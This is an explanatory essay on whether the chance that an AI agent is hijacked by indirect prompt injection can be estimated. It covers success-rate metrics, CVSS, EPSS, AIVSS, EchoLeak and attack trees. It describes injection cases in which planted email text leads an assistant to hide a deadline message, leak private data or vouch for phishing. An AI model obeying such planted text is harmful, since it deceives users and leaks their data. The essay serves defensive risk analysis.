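# Can the probability that an AI agent gets hijacked be meaningfully estimated?

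## What is being estimated when someone gives the chance that an agent is hijacked?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that continues text, like the one behind ChatGPT) connected to tools that let it read outside data and take actions such as sending email or running code. The term has no settled definition. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses a similar working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

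Hijacking means making an agent carry out an attacker's task by placing instructions in data it reads. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the user's machine, only an email, web page or shared file that the agent opens while working. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

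Anyone deciding whether to give an agent access to a mailbox would like to know how likely it is to be hijacked, and developers now publish percentages that appear to answer this. Readers have to know what such a percentage measures before they can judge whether to trust it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent works from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever data the surrounding software fetches for the task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says current agents are vulnerable to hijacking because they generally combine the trusted instructions and the outside data into a single input.

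In SQL injection, a similar flaw in older software, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from quoted text. Developers can train a model to favour text marked as instructions, and filters can catch some attacks, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. The risk may therefore never fall to zero.

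Hijacking is measured as a rate because the flaw that allows it persists at some level. If the flaw had a complete fix, it would be enough to ask whether the firm had installed it. The agent's behaviour is also partly random, so the same agent may obey a poisoned message once and ignore the same message another time.

### An email assistant with a poisoned message

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in. The assistant calls a tool that returns the recent messages. One message is about a critical deadline. Another looks like marketing, but an attacker wrote part of it, and that part instructs the assistant to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary.

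All of this reaches the model as one text, along with the user's request. If the model treats the planted passage as part of its instructions, it calls the mail tool to mark the deadline message as read, then writes a summary of everything else. The user sees the summary but seldom inspects the log of tool calls, so they usually don't notice anything wrong until the deadline has passed.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* uses the same set-up with higher stakes. The attacker wants the agent to send out private details from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if the agent sends them and fails if it only summarises the email.

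Hijacking an agent takes several steps, and a tester must decide how many of them an attack has to complete to count as a success. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest against a simulated email assistant, in which a winning message had to reach the model, escape the defences and trigger the mail tool with the correct details. Participants wrote 208,095 distinct messages. About 29,000 (14%) triggered the tool, and about 3,000 (1.4%) did so without a defence catching them.

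*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails containing hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. The text could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent, and the recipient would then do the damage by opening it. An assistant that obeys has carried out the attacker's task, so it has been hijacked under the definition above, but a count based on forbidden tool calls would miss it.

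### Several quantities under one name

Testers most often report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts in a test that they judged successful. A related figure is ASR at k attempts, the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeded. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to be hijacked over a year of ordinary use.

Invented figures for the email assistant illustrate the differences. Suppose it reads 20,000 emails a year, ten per task, and one email in 10,000 carries an attack on it. Suppose also that 1% of those attacks succeed and that a hijack costs the owner $5,000 on average.

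| Quantity | What it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Does this one poisoned email work? | 1% |
| Success within 50 attempts | Does an attacker who sends 50 of them get through at least once? | about 40% |
| Hijacks per task | How often does a request for a summary end in a hijack? | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hijacks per agent per year | How many should the owner expect? | 0.02, or one in fifty years |
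| Expected loss | What does this cost in an average year? | $100 |

Every row describes the same assistant in the same world. The 40% comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p = 0.01 and k = 50, which holds if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A vendor could advertise one hijack per 100,000 tasks and a critic could warn of a 40% chance that a persistent attacker gets in, and both claims would be true.

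Published figures for a single model vary just as widely. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested Claude Fable 5.1 against a fixed collection of attacks and reported a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for fifteen. It also tested the model on coding tasks against an automated attacker that had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. With the dedicated injection detectors off, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With the detectors on, the figures were 2.05% and 18 of 40. The chance that this model is hijacked could therefore be correctly given as 0.1%, 78% (31 of 40 scenarios) or several values in between.

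Statisticians call the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate an estimand, and a hijacking probability quoted alone leaves it unstated. For hijacking, the estimand includes the attacker, the agent and its defences, the tasks, the number of tries and what counts as success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this matters with a medical trial. Comparing 65% survival on a new drug with 40% on the old one is worthless if the researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three. According to the paper, studies of attacks on AI systems commonly do something equivalent, though no sensible medical study would.

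Even the denominator of a hijacking rate needs to be stated. Participants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They could watch how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers divide successes by attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%, but dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

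### From one attempt to a year

The owner of the email assistant mostly cares about the yearly figure, which breaks into three factors:

**expected hijacks per year = items read per year × share carrying an attack × chance that such an attack succeeds**

In the example, 20,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.02. Multiplying by the average loss per hijack gives the expected loss.

The number of items read depends on the deployment, including how many mailboxes the firm connects and how often the assistant runs. The share carrying an attack depends mainly on how many attackers bother and whom they choose. This share determines the encounter rate, meaning how often a deployed agent reads content that contains an attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes that attackers cannot control whether or when an agent reads the content they plant. The share also depends on the deployment, since a spam filter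 removes some attacks before the assistant sees them and a publicly listed address probably attracts more. The chance of success is the factor closest to being a property of the agent, meaning the model together with its defences, but it also depends on attackers because it is always the chance that a particular kind of attack succeeds.

The formula is simple, but it is easy to use the wrong numbers in it. If an attacker sends the assistant fifty poisoned emails, those are fifty items, and the matching rate is success per attempt. Using the 40% for fifty attempts would count the repeated attempts twice. The success rate must also refer to the attacks that actually arrive. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 are crude and work once in 10,000 tries, while the remaining one is skilled and works once in ten. The average chance of success is then about 0.11%, so using the 10% from a test with skilled attackers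 would overstate the yearly figure by a factor of about ninety. Using contest data can lead to this error. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the conversation so far and told them exactly which action to trigger, knowledge that real attackers usually lack. They present their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as real-world attack frequencies. The factors also change over time, because attackers can adapt to a defence or move towards agents that prove easy to hijack.

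The expected number of hijacks is also different from the probability of having any. For one assistant with an expected 0.02 hijacks a year, the two are nearly equal. For a firm with 1,000 such assistants, the expected number is 20, and if hijacks are independent, a year without one is practically impossible. But Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, and *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, makes the same observation about shared web pages and documents, which an attacker has to poison only once. In the extreme case, all 1,000 assistants are hijacked at once, on average once in fifty years, and a firm that could handle 20 separate hijacks a year might not survive that. The expected number is still 20 a year, but the chance of any hijack in a given year is 2%.

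### Frequency, belief and calibration

Probability has two common readings, and both are used in estimating the chance that an agent is hijacked. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over many repetitions under fixed conditions. An attack success rate fits this reading because testers can send the same email to the same agent a thousand times. On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability is how strongly someone with certain evidence expects an event, including a one-off event such as a hijack of a particular firm's assistant next year. Since the year can't be repeated, a yearly forecast is partly a judgement, even when one of its factors was measured in a laboratory.

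Judgements can still be tested for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen. Suppose an analyst gives each of 1,000 email assistants, at unrelated firms, a 2% chance of being hijacked at least once in the coming year. No single assistant's outcome could show whether the estimate was right, but about 20 of the 1,000 should be hijacked. If 200 are, the estimate was too low by a factor of ten.

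People easily mistake precision for calibration. The overall contest rate of 3.2% comes from more than 270,000 attempts, so its margin of error would be below a tenth of a percentage point if the attempts were independent. They were not quite independent, because a small number of skilled participants had an outsized influence. But even a precise contest rate doesn't help anyone estimate how many poisoned emails will reach a given office, and a forecast of "2.37% a year" based on that rate could be off by a factor of a hundred.

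A tester may rank ten agents correctly, from easiest to hardest to hijack, with every percentage ten times too low. The ranking is enough for a buyer who has already decided to deploy an agent and only wants the safest, but a buyer deciding whether to deploy one at all needs to know the size of the risk. Conversely, an analyst who gives every agent the same average figure may be well calibrated but unable to tell which agents are harder to hijack.

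### Is a rough number better than "medium"?

Many organisations rate their risks as high, medium or low. The argument against this is that two managers can both write "medium" without noticing that one means a hijack a decade and the other means one a month. Nobody can multiply "medium" by a number of mailboxes or weigh it against the price of a safeguard. Events can't prove it wrong either, whereas an estimate of "one in fifty years" is hard to defend after a second incident. Google values its automated attacks partly as "a measurable way to track security improvements". VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, argues for numbers from a buyer's point of view, using Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8%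 of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. A single verbal rating for the model would have hidden this difference, which matters when deciding where to use it.

Sceptics reply that a number may seem more authoritative than its basis justifies. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study of jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get forbidden answers out of a model. The study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, and concluded that the new method was more effective. But it counted the new method as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the rival was allowed only one response per request. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of harm per response becomes a 98% chance of at least one harmful response. Both percentages accurately described what the researchers observed, but they did not show that the new method was more effective.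 Anthropic warns of a related problem in its own field, where good results against a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

Designers can also proceed with hardly any estimate. David C advises them to assume that a hijacked agent gives the attacker everything its tools can do, and to restrict the tools accordingly. This means setting the chance of success in the formula to 1 and checking whether the result is bearable. An assistant that reads strangers' mail, for example, would be unable to send or alter messages. The advice is sound if the owner can do without those powers. Otherwise, David C advises abandoning that use of the agent if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge that without at least a rough idea of the risk's size.

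People usually rely on some estimate, whether or not they state it, and they disagree about whether stating it helps. For the email assistant, the estimate should be a range. If the share of emails carrying an attack could be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a million, the assistant could be hijacked as often as once every five years or as rarely as once every five thousand. Those who want numbers will say that even this range is useful because it shows which factor most needs measuring. Sceptics will expect someone to quote the middle of the range in a budget meeting and forget the rest. Tests of agents can't settle whether that would happen, because it depends on how people behave.

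## Does a CVSS score say how likely a hijack is?

Security teams most often score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The score measures how severe a vulnerability would be if an attacker exploited it, not the probability that anyone will. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, titled a section of its user guide for version 3.1 "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". Many users treat it as a measure of risk anyway. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who score vulnerabilities at work, of whom 56% used CVSS in risk assessments and 59% used it to decide what to fix first.

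### How ratings become a score

In version 3.1, an evaluator rates a vulnerability on eight criteria. Four concern what an attack requires: where the attacker must be (anywhere on the internet, on a nearby network, logged in to the machine, or physically present), whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another person must do something, such as click a link. Three concern the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, is whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component.

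Each rating has a fixed numerical value. The four about the attack's requirements combine as follows:

**exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction**

Suppose a flaw is easy to exploit over the internet without an account, but only if the victim clicks a link. It exposes confidential data but doesn't alter or disable anything. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84. A separate formula for impact gives 3.60. Adding the two and rounding up to one decimal place gives 6.5, which counts as medium. High scores start at 7.0 and critical scores at 9.0.

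The CVSS working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups by judgement, then looked for a formula that reproduced the groups. The exploitability formula multiplies several fractions together, as a probability calculation might, but the fractions aren't frequencies. If the same flaw needed no click, the last factor would be 0.85 instead of 0.62 and exploitability would rise by 37%, but that increase doesn't come from counting attacks.

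CVSS then adds exploitability to impact, which takes the score further from a measure of risk. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by impact, so it falls to almost nothing when the likelihood does. Under CVSS, a flaw that does total damage scores 9.8 if it is as easy to exploit as the scale allows. It still scores 6.0 if the attacker needs physical access, high privileges, favourable conditions and the victim's help.

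Version 4.0 (FIRST, 2023) has no such formula. FIRST's experts grouped about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets and ranked the sets by comparing them. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes each set as a combination of six intermediate ratings. Scoring software finds a vulnerability's set and looks up the score in a table, with small adjustments within the set. Ranking avoids the odd multiplications, but it gives only an order. A vulnerability that scores 8 is worse, in the experts' opinion, than one that scores 4, but it isn't necessarily twice as harmful or twice as likely to be attacked.

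### Does the score hold up as a measurement?

*Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC, concluded that the CVSS formula lacked empirical or theoretical justification. Ratings such as "low" and "high" are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distance between them, so multiplying them makes about as much sense as multiplying the finishing places in a race. Assigning 0.62 to one rating and 0.85 to another adds a distance that the evaluator never judged. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports Spring and colleagues' complaint that too many organisations read the base score as the risk to themselves. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), by Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, added that CVSS fails to account for context or for consequences to human life, as when the flaw is in a medical device.

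A partial answer came from Mell, Spring and colleagues, some of whom maintain CVSS. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, they accepted that the equation had features that were "non-intuitive and unjustified by the CVSS specification". But they found that its scores closely matched the maintainers' own opinions of which vulnerabilities were worse, with an average gap of 0.13 points. So the formula is a fair summary of what a group of experts thinks about severity. The study didn't test whether attackers behave as those experts would expect.

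CERT/CC's alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the score with a decision tree. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes how an organisation answers a few questions, including whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is and what the organisation would lose. The tree then turns the answers into an action. This avoids false precision, but an action, like a CVSS score, can't be multiplied by the number of mailboxes to estimate how many hijacks to expect.

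Even a sound formula depends on consistent ratings. Wunder and colleagues chose eight common weaknesses and asked each participant to score four of them. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% rated the attack as coming over the network and 30% as local. On scope, participants split roughly 60 to 40 for every vulnerability the researchers examined. One participant said that asking ten people about scope would produce "10 coin tosses". Another admitted adjusting the ratings until the score seemed right.

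Nine months later, 59 of the participants each scored two of the same vulnerabilities again. The severity band changed in 51 of the 118 repeat scorings (43%), and 68% of these participants changed at least one band. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. The researchers chose ratings that experts had described as troublesome, so scores for vulnerabilities in general are probably more consistent. Still, several of the weaknesses were among the most common in software.

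In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) examined whether attackers exploit the vulnerabilities with high CVSS scores. They used a case-control design, the method that linked smoking to lung cancer, which compares known cases with similar non-cases. Their cases were 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security firm Symantec had seen attackers exploit. They compared these with samples of vulnerabilities with similar kinds of impact from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and repeated the sampling 400 times.

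In a typical sample, attackers had exploited 48 of the 960 vulnerabilities that scored 6 or more (5%) and 4 of the 289 that scored less (1.4%). The score therefore carried some information, since a vulnerability in the higher-scoring group was more than three times as likely to have been exploited. But 95% of that group had no recorded exploitation, and about a fifth of all the vulnerabilities that Symantec saw exploited had scored below 6. In the 2014 version of their paper, Allodi and Massacci concluded that fixing a vulnerability just because it had a high score was equivalent to picking one at random. They studied an older version of CVSS, and Symantec's antivirus data largely missed attacks aimed at a single organisation, but neither limitation suggests that a score of 9 corresponds to any particular probability.

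### A score that is a probability

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which does give a probability. For every publicly listed vulnerability, EPSS estimates the chance that attackers somewhere will exploit it within the next 30 days, and FIRST updates the estimates daily.

The estimates come from a machine-learning model trained on past cases to identify which combinations of inputs came before real exploitation. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists some of these inputs: the vendor, the vulnerability's age, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, mentions online and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. Empirical Security, which builds the model, reports in *Introducing EPSS v4* that it collects evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, including detections of malware on users' machines. The first version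 of the model used 16 variables and fitted in a spreadsheet, while the third used about 1,500.

Unlike CVSS scores, EPSS scores can be tested against which vulnerabilities attackers are detected exploiting within 30 days. The developers compared EPSS with the common rule of fixing every vulnerability that scores 7 or more on CVSS. That rule selected 50.7% of all scored vulnerabilities, including 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the next 30 days, but attackers exploited only about 6% of the vulnerabilities it selected. An EPSS threshold set to give roughly the same coverage selected only 6% of all vulnerabilities, and attackers exploited 47% of those.

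The current version of EPSS is the fifth, which Empirical Security announced for 15 June 2026. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, where guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The score measures ranking, so halving every probability wouldn't change it. The company says it also improved calibration, which matters to anyone who uses the probabilities in a risk calculation, but the announcement gives no figures. Outsiders can check the calibration only roughly, because FIRST doesn't release the data or the model. They can use the US government's public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities instead, but *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the date a vulnerability enters the catalogue doesn't show when exploitation began.

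Even a perfectly calibrated EPSS score wouldn't be a particular firm's chance of being attacked. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited vulnerabilities never turned up in more than 0.02% of organisations. If such a vulnerability has an EPSS score of 50%, the chance that attackers use it against an average organisation in the next 30 days is at most about 1 in 10,000. An organisation that read the 50% as its own risk would overstate that risk by a factor of at least about 5,000.

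In May 2025, Peter Mell of the US standards agency NIST and Jonathan Spring, by then at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, proposed a metric called likely exploited vulnerabilities (LEV). It combines a vulnerability's past EPSS scores from successive 30-day periods to estimate the chance that attackers have already exploited it. If the score was 2% in each of twelve periods, the chance of at least one exploitation is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. This is the formula for repeated attempts from the email example, applied to 30-day periods, and it also assumes independence. Mell and Spring asked for industry partners with data on real exploitation to help measure how well LEV performs.

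### Why a hijacking rate fits neither system

Both systems start from an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Each entry usually describes one mistake in one product that a software update can fix. No update fixes an agent's tendency to follow planted instructions, and there is no natural way to divide that tendency into entries.

CVSS also doesn't account for how often an attack succeeds. Its ratings suit flaws that work whenever the right conditions hold, but one agent may obey a poisoned message one time in five and another one time in five thousand. Evaluators would probably give both agents the same ratings, because in each case the attacker works over the internet, needs no account and can reach the same data. They might argue that the model's randomness is a condition outside the attacker's control and rate attack complexity as high, which would lower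 the score for a typical data leak from 7.5 to 5.9. But complexity has only two levels, and that argument applies equally to both agents. Claude Opus 4.6 could easily get the same score in a coding environment and a graphical interface, even though Anthropic's results for the two differed sharply.

Part of the trouble with EPSS is that it estimates the chance that someone, somewhere exploits a vulnerability in the next 30 days. For an email assistant with millions of users, that chance may be close to 100%, and it would stay there even if the developers made the assistant ten times harder to hijack. The chance that one owner's assistant gets hijacked in a year depends on the encounter rate and the success rate, and EPSS estimates neither.

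The other obstacle is a lack of suitable data. EPSS learns from hundreds of thousands of listed vulnerabilities and from sensors that detect known exploits in network traffic and on computers. Text that hijacks an agent can be worded in countless ways, and the resulting action may look like ordinary work, such as marking a message as read. When a developer retrains the model, data about the earlier version may also no longer apply to the new one. A forecasting model for hijacks is possible in principle, but it would need a different kind of data.

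### EchoLeak, one flaw with two scores

Some hijacks do receive a CVE number, usually because the software around the model had a definite flaw. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which researchers at the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers a worker's questions by searching their email, files and chats. An attacker could send the worker an email containing planted instructions, which the worker didn't have to open. If the worker later asked a question that made Copilot retrieve the email, the instructions could lead Copilot to put confidential information in its answer in a form that made the worker's browser send it to the attacker. The attack had to get past a filter for planted instructions and protections meant to stop data from leaving through links and images. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said in June 2025 that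 no customers had been affected.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical), while the NVD scored it at 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack works over the network, has low complexity, and needs neither privileges nor user interaction, so both scores include the same exploitability value of 3.9. The scores differ only because of how each rated the damage. Microsoft judged that the harm reached beyond the vulnerable component and included a small loss of integrity, while the NVD recorded only a loss of confidentiality within the component. Most of the gap comes from the rating for scope, which covers whether the harm reaches beyond the component. Wunder and colleagues found that people split 60 to 40 on that rating.

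Their agreement on user interaction is also questionable. The attack works only after the worker asks Copilot something. In a similar case, FIRST's published examples count a visit to a web page with malicious code stored on it as user interaction. Only 58% of participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey rated that case as FIRST does. Applying FIRST's reasoning to EchoLeak would give two more scores.

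| Ratings of the damage | No user interaction | User interaction required |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's | 9.3 (critical) | 8.2 (high) |
| The NVD's | 7.5 (high) | 6.5 (medium) |

A competent evaluator could defend any of the four. None of them depends on how often the planted email worked when Aim Security tried it, or on how many such emails anyone sent. An EPSS score for EchoLeak would also be of little use to someone who runs Copilot today, because Microsoft has closed that route. EPSS only scores vulnerabilities that have a CVE number, so it doesn't cover the chance that a differently worded email gets through some other way.

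### OWASP's score for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has drafted an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to cover what CVSS omits. Version 0.5, from 2025, keeps the CVSS base score and adds a second score for the agent itself. Evaluators rate ten characteristics as 0, 0.5 or 1, so the total runs from 0 to 10. These characteristics include how autonomously the agent acts, what tools it can use, whether it keeps a memory between tasks, how unpredictable it is and how hard its decisions are to inspect. The final score is the average of this total and the CVSS score, and a multiplier lowers it if nobody has reported exploitation.

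The ten AIVSS ratings record things that matter. An assistant that can send email may contain the same flaw as one that can only summarise it, but a hijack of the first can do much more. CVSS captures this difference only indirectly, through its ratings of damage. To complete the AIVSS list, a team has to write down which tools its agent holds and how much it does without approval, which is useful whatever the final score.

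The number itself is harder to defend, because including the agent characteristics can lower it, even though the draft presents them as things that amplify risk. Suppose an evaluator gives Copilot a total of 5 for these characteristics. Ignoring the multiplier, the result is (9.3 + 5) / 2 = 7.15 with Microsoft's CVSS score for EchoLeak and (7.5 + 5) / 2 = 6.25 with the NVD's. Both results are lower than the original CVSS scores, as they will be whenever the characteristics total less than the CVSS score. The gap between Microsoft's and the NVD's scores also shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.9, but only because the formula halves it.

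The designers chose a plain sum and a plain average rather than deriving weights from data about attacks, so tool use counts as much as opacity, and the ten characteristics together count as much as the whole of CVSS. Spring and colleagues' objection to arithmetic on ordinal ratings also applies to these ten ratings. An agent's tools may matter five times as much as its memory, or unpredictability may sometimes protect an agent by making attacks unreliable. The only way to find out would be to compare the characteristics of agents that attackers have hijacked with those of similar agents they haven't, as Allodi and Massacci did for ordinary vulnerabilities.

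## Can an attack tree combine the chances of single steps into one?

A damaging hijack takes several steps, and someone who can't estimate the overall chance may still be able to estimate the chance of each step. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps joined by AND and OR. Once every step has a probability, simple arithmetic combines them into the probability that the attacker reaches the goal. Neither CVSS nor EPSS provides that probability for an agent.

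The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised the method in *Attack Trees* (1999), though the survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) credits the original idea to Weiss's "threat logic trees". In Schneier's example, a burglar can get into a safe by picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. Any of these is enough, so the tree joins them with OR. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the burglar has to both listen in and get the owner to say it, so the tree joins those two steps with AND.

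Schneier put costs on the steps. An AND adds up the costs of its steps, and an OR takes the cheapest route. In one version, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the burglar switches to another route. Schneier also listed the probability of success as a value that steps could carry. The usual rules for probabilities are:

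**AND: chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

**OR: chance of success = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

The OR rule extends the earlier formula for repeated attempts to routes with different chances of success, since the attacker fails only if every route fails. Both rules assume that the steps are independent.

### The email assistant, step by step

Suppose an attacker emails the assistant an instruction to send out a private document. All five steps must succeed, so the tree joins them with AND. The figures are invented.

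| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | 0.9 | 90% |
| The assistant reads it | 0.8 | 72% |
| The model follows the instruction | 0.02 | 1.44% |
| The mail tool allows the action | 0.5 | 0.72% |
| The outgoing filter misses it | 0.3 | 0.22% |

The attacker succeeds with about one poisoned email in 460, or 0.22%. If a shared document is a second, independent route with a 0.1% chance of success, the OR rule gives a 0.32% chance that at least one of the two succeeds.

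The 0.22% applies to each email the attacker sends. The yearly formula from the email example counts emails the assistant reads, so the figure to use in it is the product of the last three steps, 0.3%. Using 0.22% would count the first two steps twice.

In any particular assistant, the mail tool either allows this action or doesn't. If the 0.5 for the tool only reflects an analyst's ignorance of the settings, the true chance is either 0.43% or zero, and the analyst could find out which by checking the settings.

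Even the way someone draws the tree can change the result. In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk formally defined a tree as a collection of possible attacks, so two trees that describe the same attacks should give the same result. They showed that this holds if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition. Costs meet this condition, and Mauw and Oostdijk remark that "all reasonable attributes encountered in practice" do.

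The probability rules above can give different answers for the same attack, depending on how the analyst draws the tree. Suppose an attacker has two ways to plant an instruction, each with a 40% chance of working, and both then need the same tool permission, which has a 50% chance of being on. An analyst who draws the permission once, after the two routes have joined, gets 0.5 × 0.64 = 32%. One who draws it separately in each branch gets 20% per branch and 36% overall. The correct answer is 32%, because a single setting governs both routes, whereas the second tree treats the permission as independent in each branch. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) similarly warns that multiplying probabilities is only approximate when an attack graph, which maps how one break-in leads to another, contains loops.

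Another OR rule avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker tries only the route most likely to succeed, so both drawings give 20%. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) attributes the rule to Yager. The rule suits an attacker who gets one chance, but it understates the risk from one who can try every route.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the chances along an AND is always correct if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. But people usually test the steps separately. A developer might run the outgoing filter on a collection of attacks and find that it misses 30%. The figure that belongs in the tree is the share it misses among attacks that have already fooled the model.

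Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 poisoned emails and the model follows 20 of them. If the filter misses 30% of those 20, six get past it. But if every text that fools the model also fools the filter, all 20 get past, and the attack's chance of success per email sent rises from 0.22% to 0.72%. The filter could still miss 30% of all 1,000 emails, so testing it alone would not reveal this overlap.

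Some of this is likely in practice. The filter is often a language model too, and may even come from the same developer as the agent's model. Models trained on similar text probably make similar mistakes, so the filter may pass an instruction that the agent would treat as part of the user's request. The planted text may also directly sway a filter that reads it. Attackers who can test their messages will keep the ones that beat both the filter and the agent. A rule that lets the assistant email only listed addresses fails for different reasons, since persuasive wording has no effect on it.

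Dependence can also help the defender. If only blatant instructions work on the model, the filter may catch them more often than average, which would put the true figure below 0.22%. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the defences missed about one in ten of the messages that triggered the mail tool. An attack tree needs conditional figures like this one, although this one describes contest entries.

A Bayesian network is a diagram that can represent dependence between events. Arrows run from each event to the events it influences, and each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer attached such networks to attack trees in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions* (2014) because they considered independence unrealistic. In their example, a computer has a 60% chance of having anti-virus software installed.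 If installed, the software has a 90% chance of running, and otherwise it can't run. The chance that it is running is therefore 54%, and so is the chance that it is both installed and running. A tree that treated the two events as independent would multiply 60% by 54% and get 32% for the chance of both.

Their tables, which they filled in by intuition, imply that the attacker infects the computer about 29% of the time. Multiplying the same overall rates as if the steps were independent gives nearly the same result, about 30%, because the errors from ignoring different dependences happen to cancel. So assuming independence can be harmless, but the analyst can't tell without also doing the calculation with the dependences included.

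For the email assistant, the network could include the attacker's skill as a common cause. Suppose 5% of poisoned emails come from skilled attackers, and these fool the model 30% of the time and the filter 90% of the time. The rest fool the model 0.5% of the time and the filter 27% of the time. The overall rates are still about 2% and 30%, as in the table, but the chance of a successful attack is now 0.53%. The network handles the dependence correctly, but it needs more numbers, including the share of poisoned emails that come from skilled attackers.

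### Errors that multiply

The first two figures in the table can't be far too low, since raising both to 1 would increase the result by less than 40%. The last three are less certain. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of eight and lie anywhere from 0.03% to 1.7%.

In the worst case, all three guesses err in the same direction and the result is off by a factor of eight. If each guess is equally likely to be twice or half the true value, and the errors are unrelated, this happens only one time in four. Otherwise the errors partly cancel and the result is off by a factor of two. But one analyst's errors are often related, since someone too optimistic about the model may well be too optimistic about the filter.

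Uncertainty also raises the average. Across the eight possible combinations of errors, the true chance averages about 0.42%, nearly double the 0.22% from the best guesses, because the high cases add more than the low ones subtract. Someone who owns many assistants and relies on the best guesses would therefore expect too few hijacks. Analysts account for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each step's range, multiplies the values and records the spread of results. This carries the stated uncertainty through the tree, but it can't correct ranges that were too narrow.

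### Routes that nobody drew

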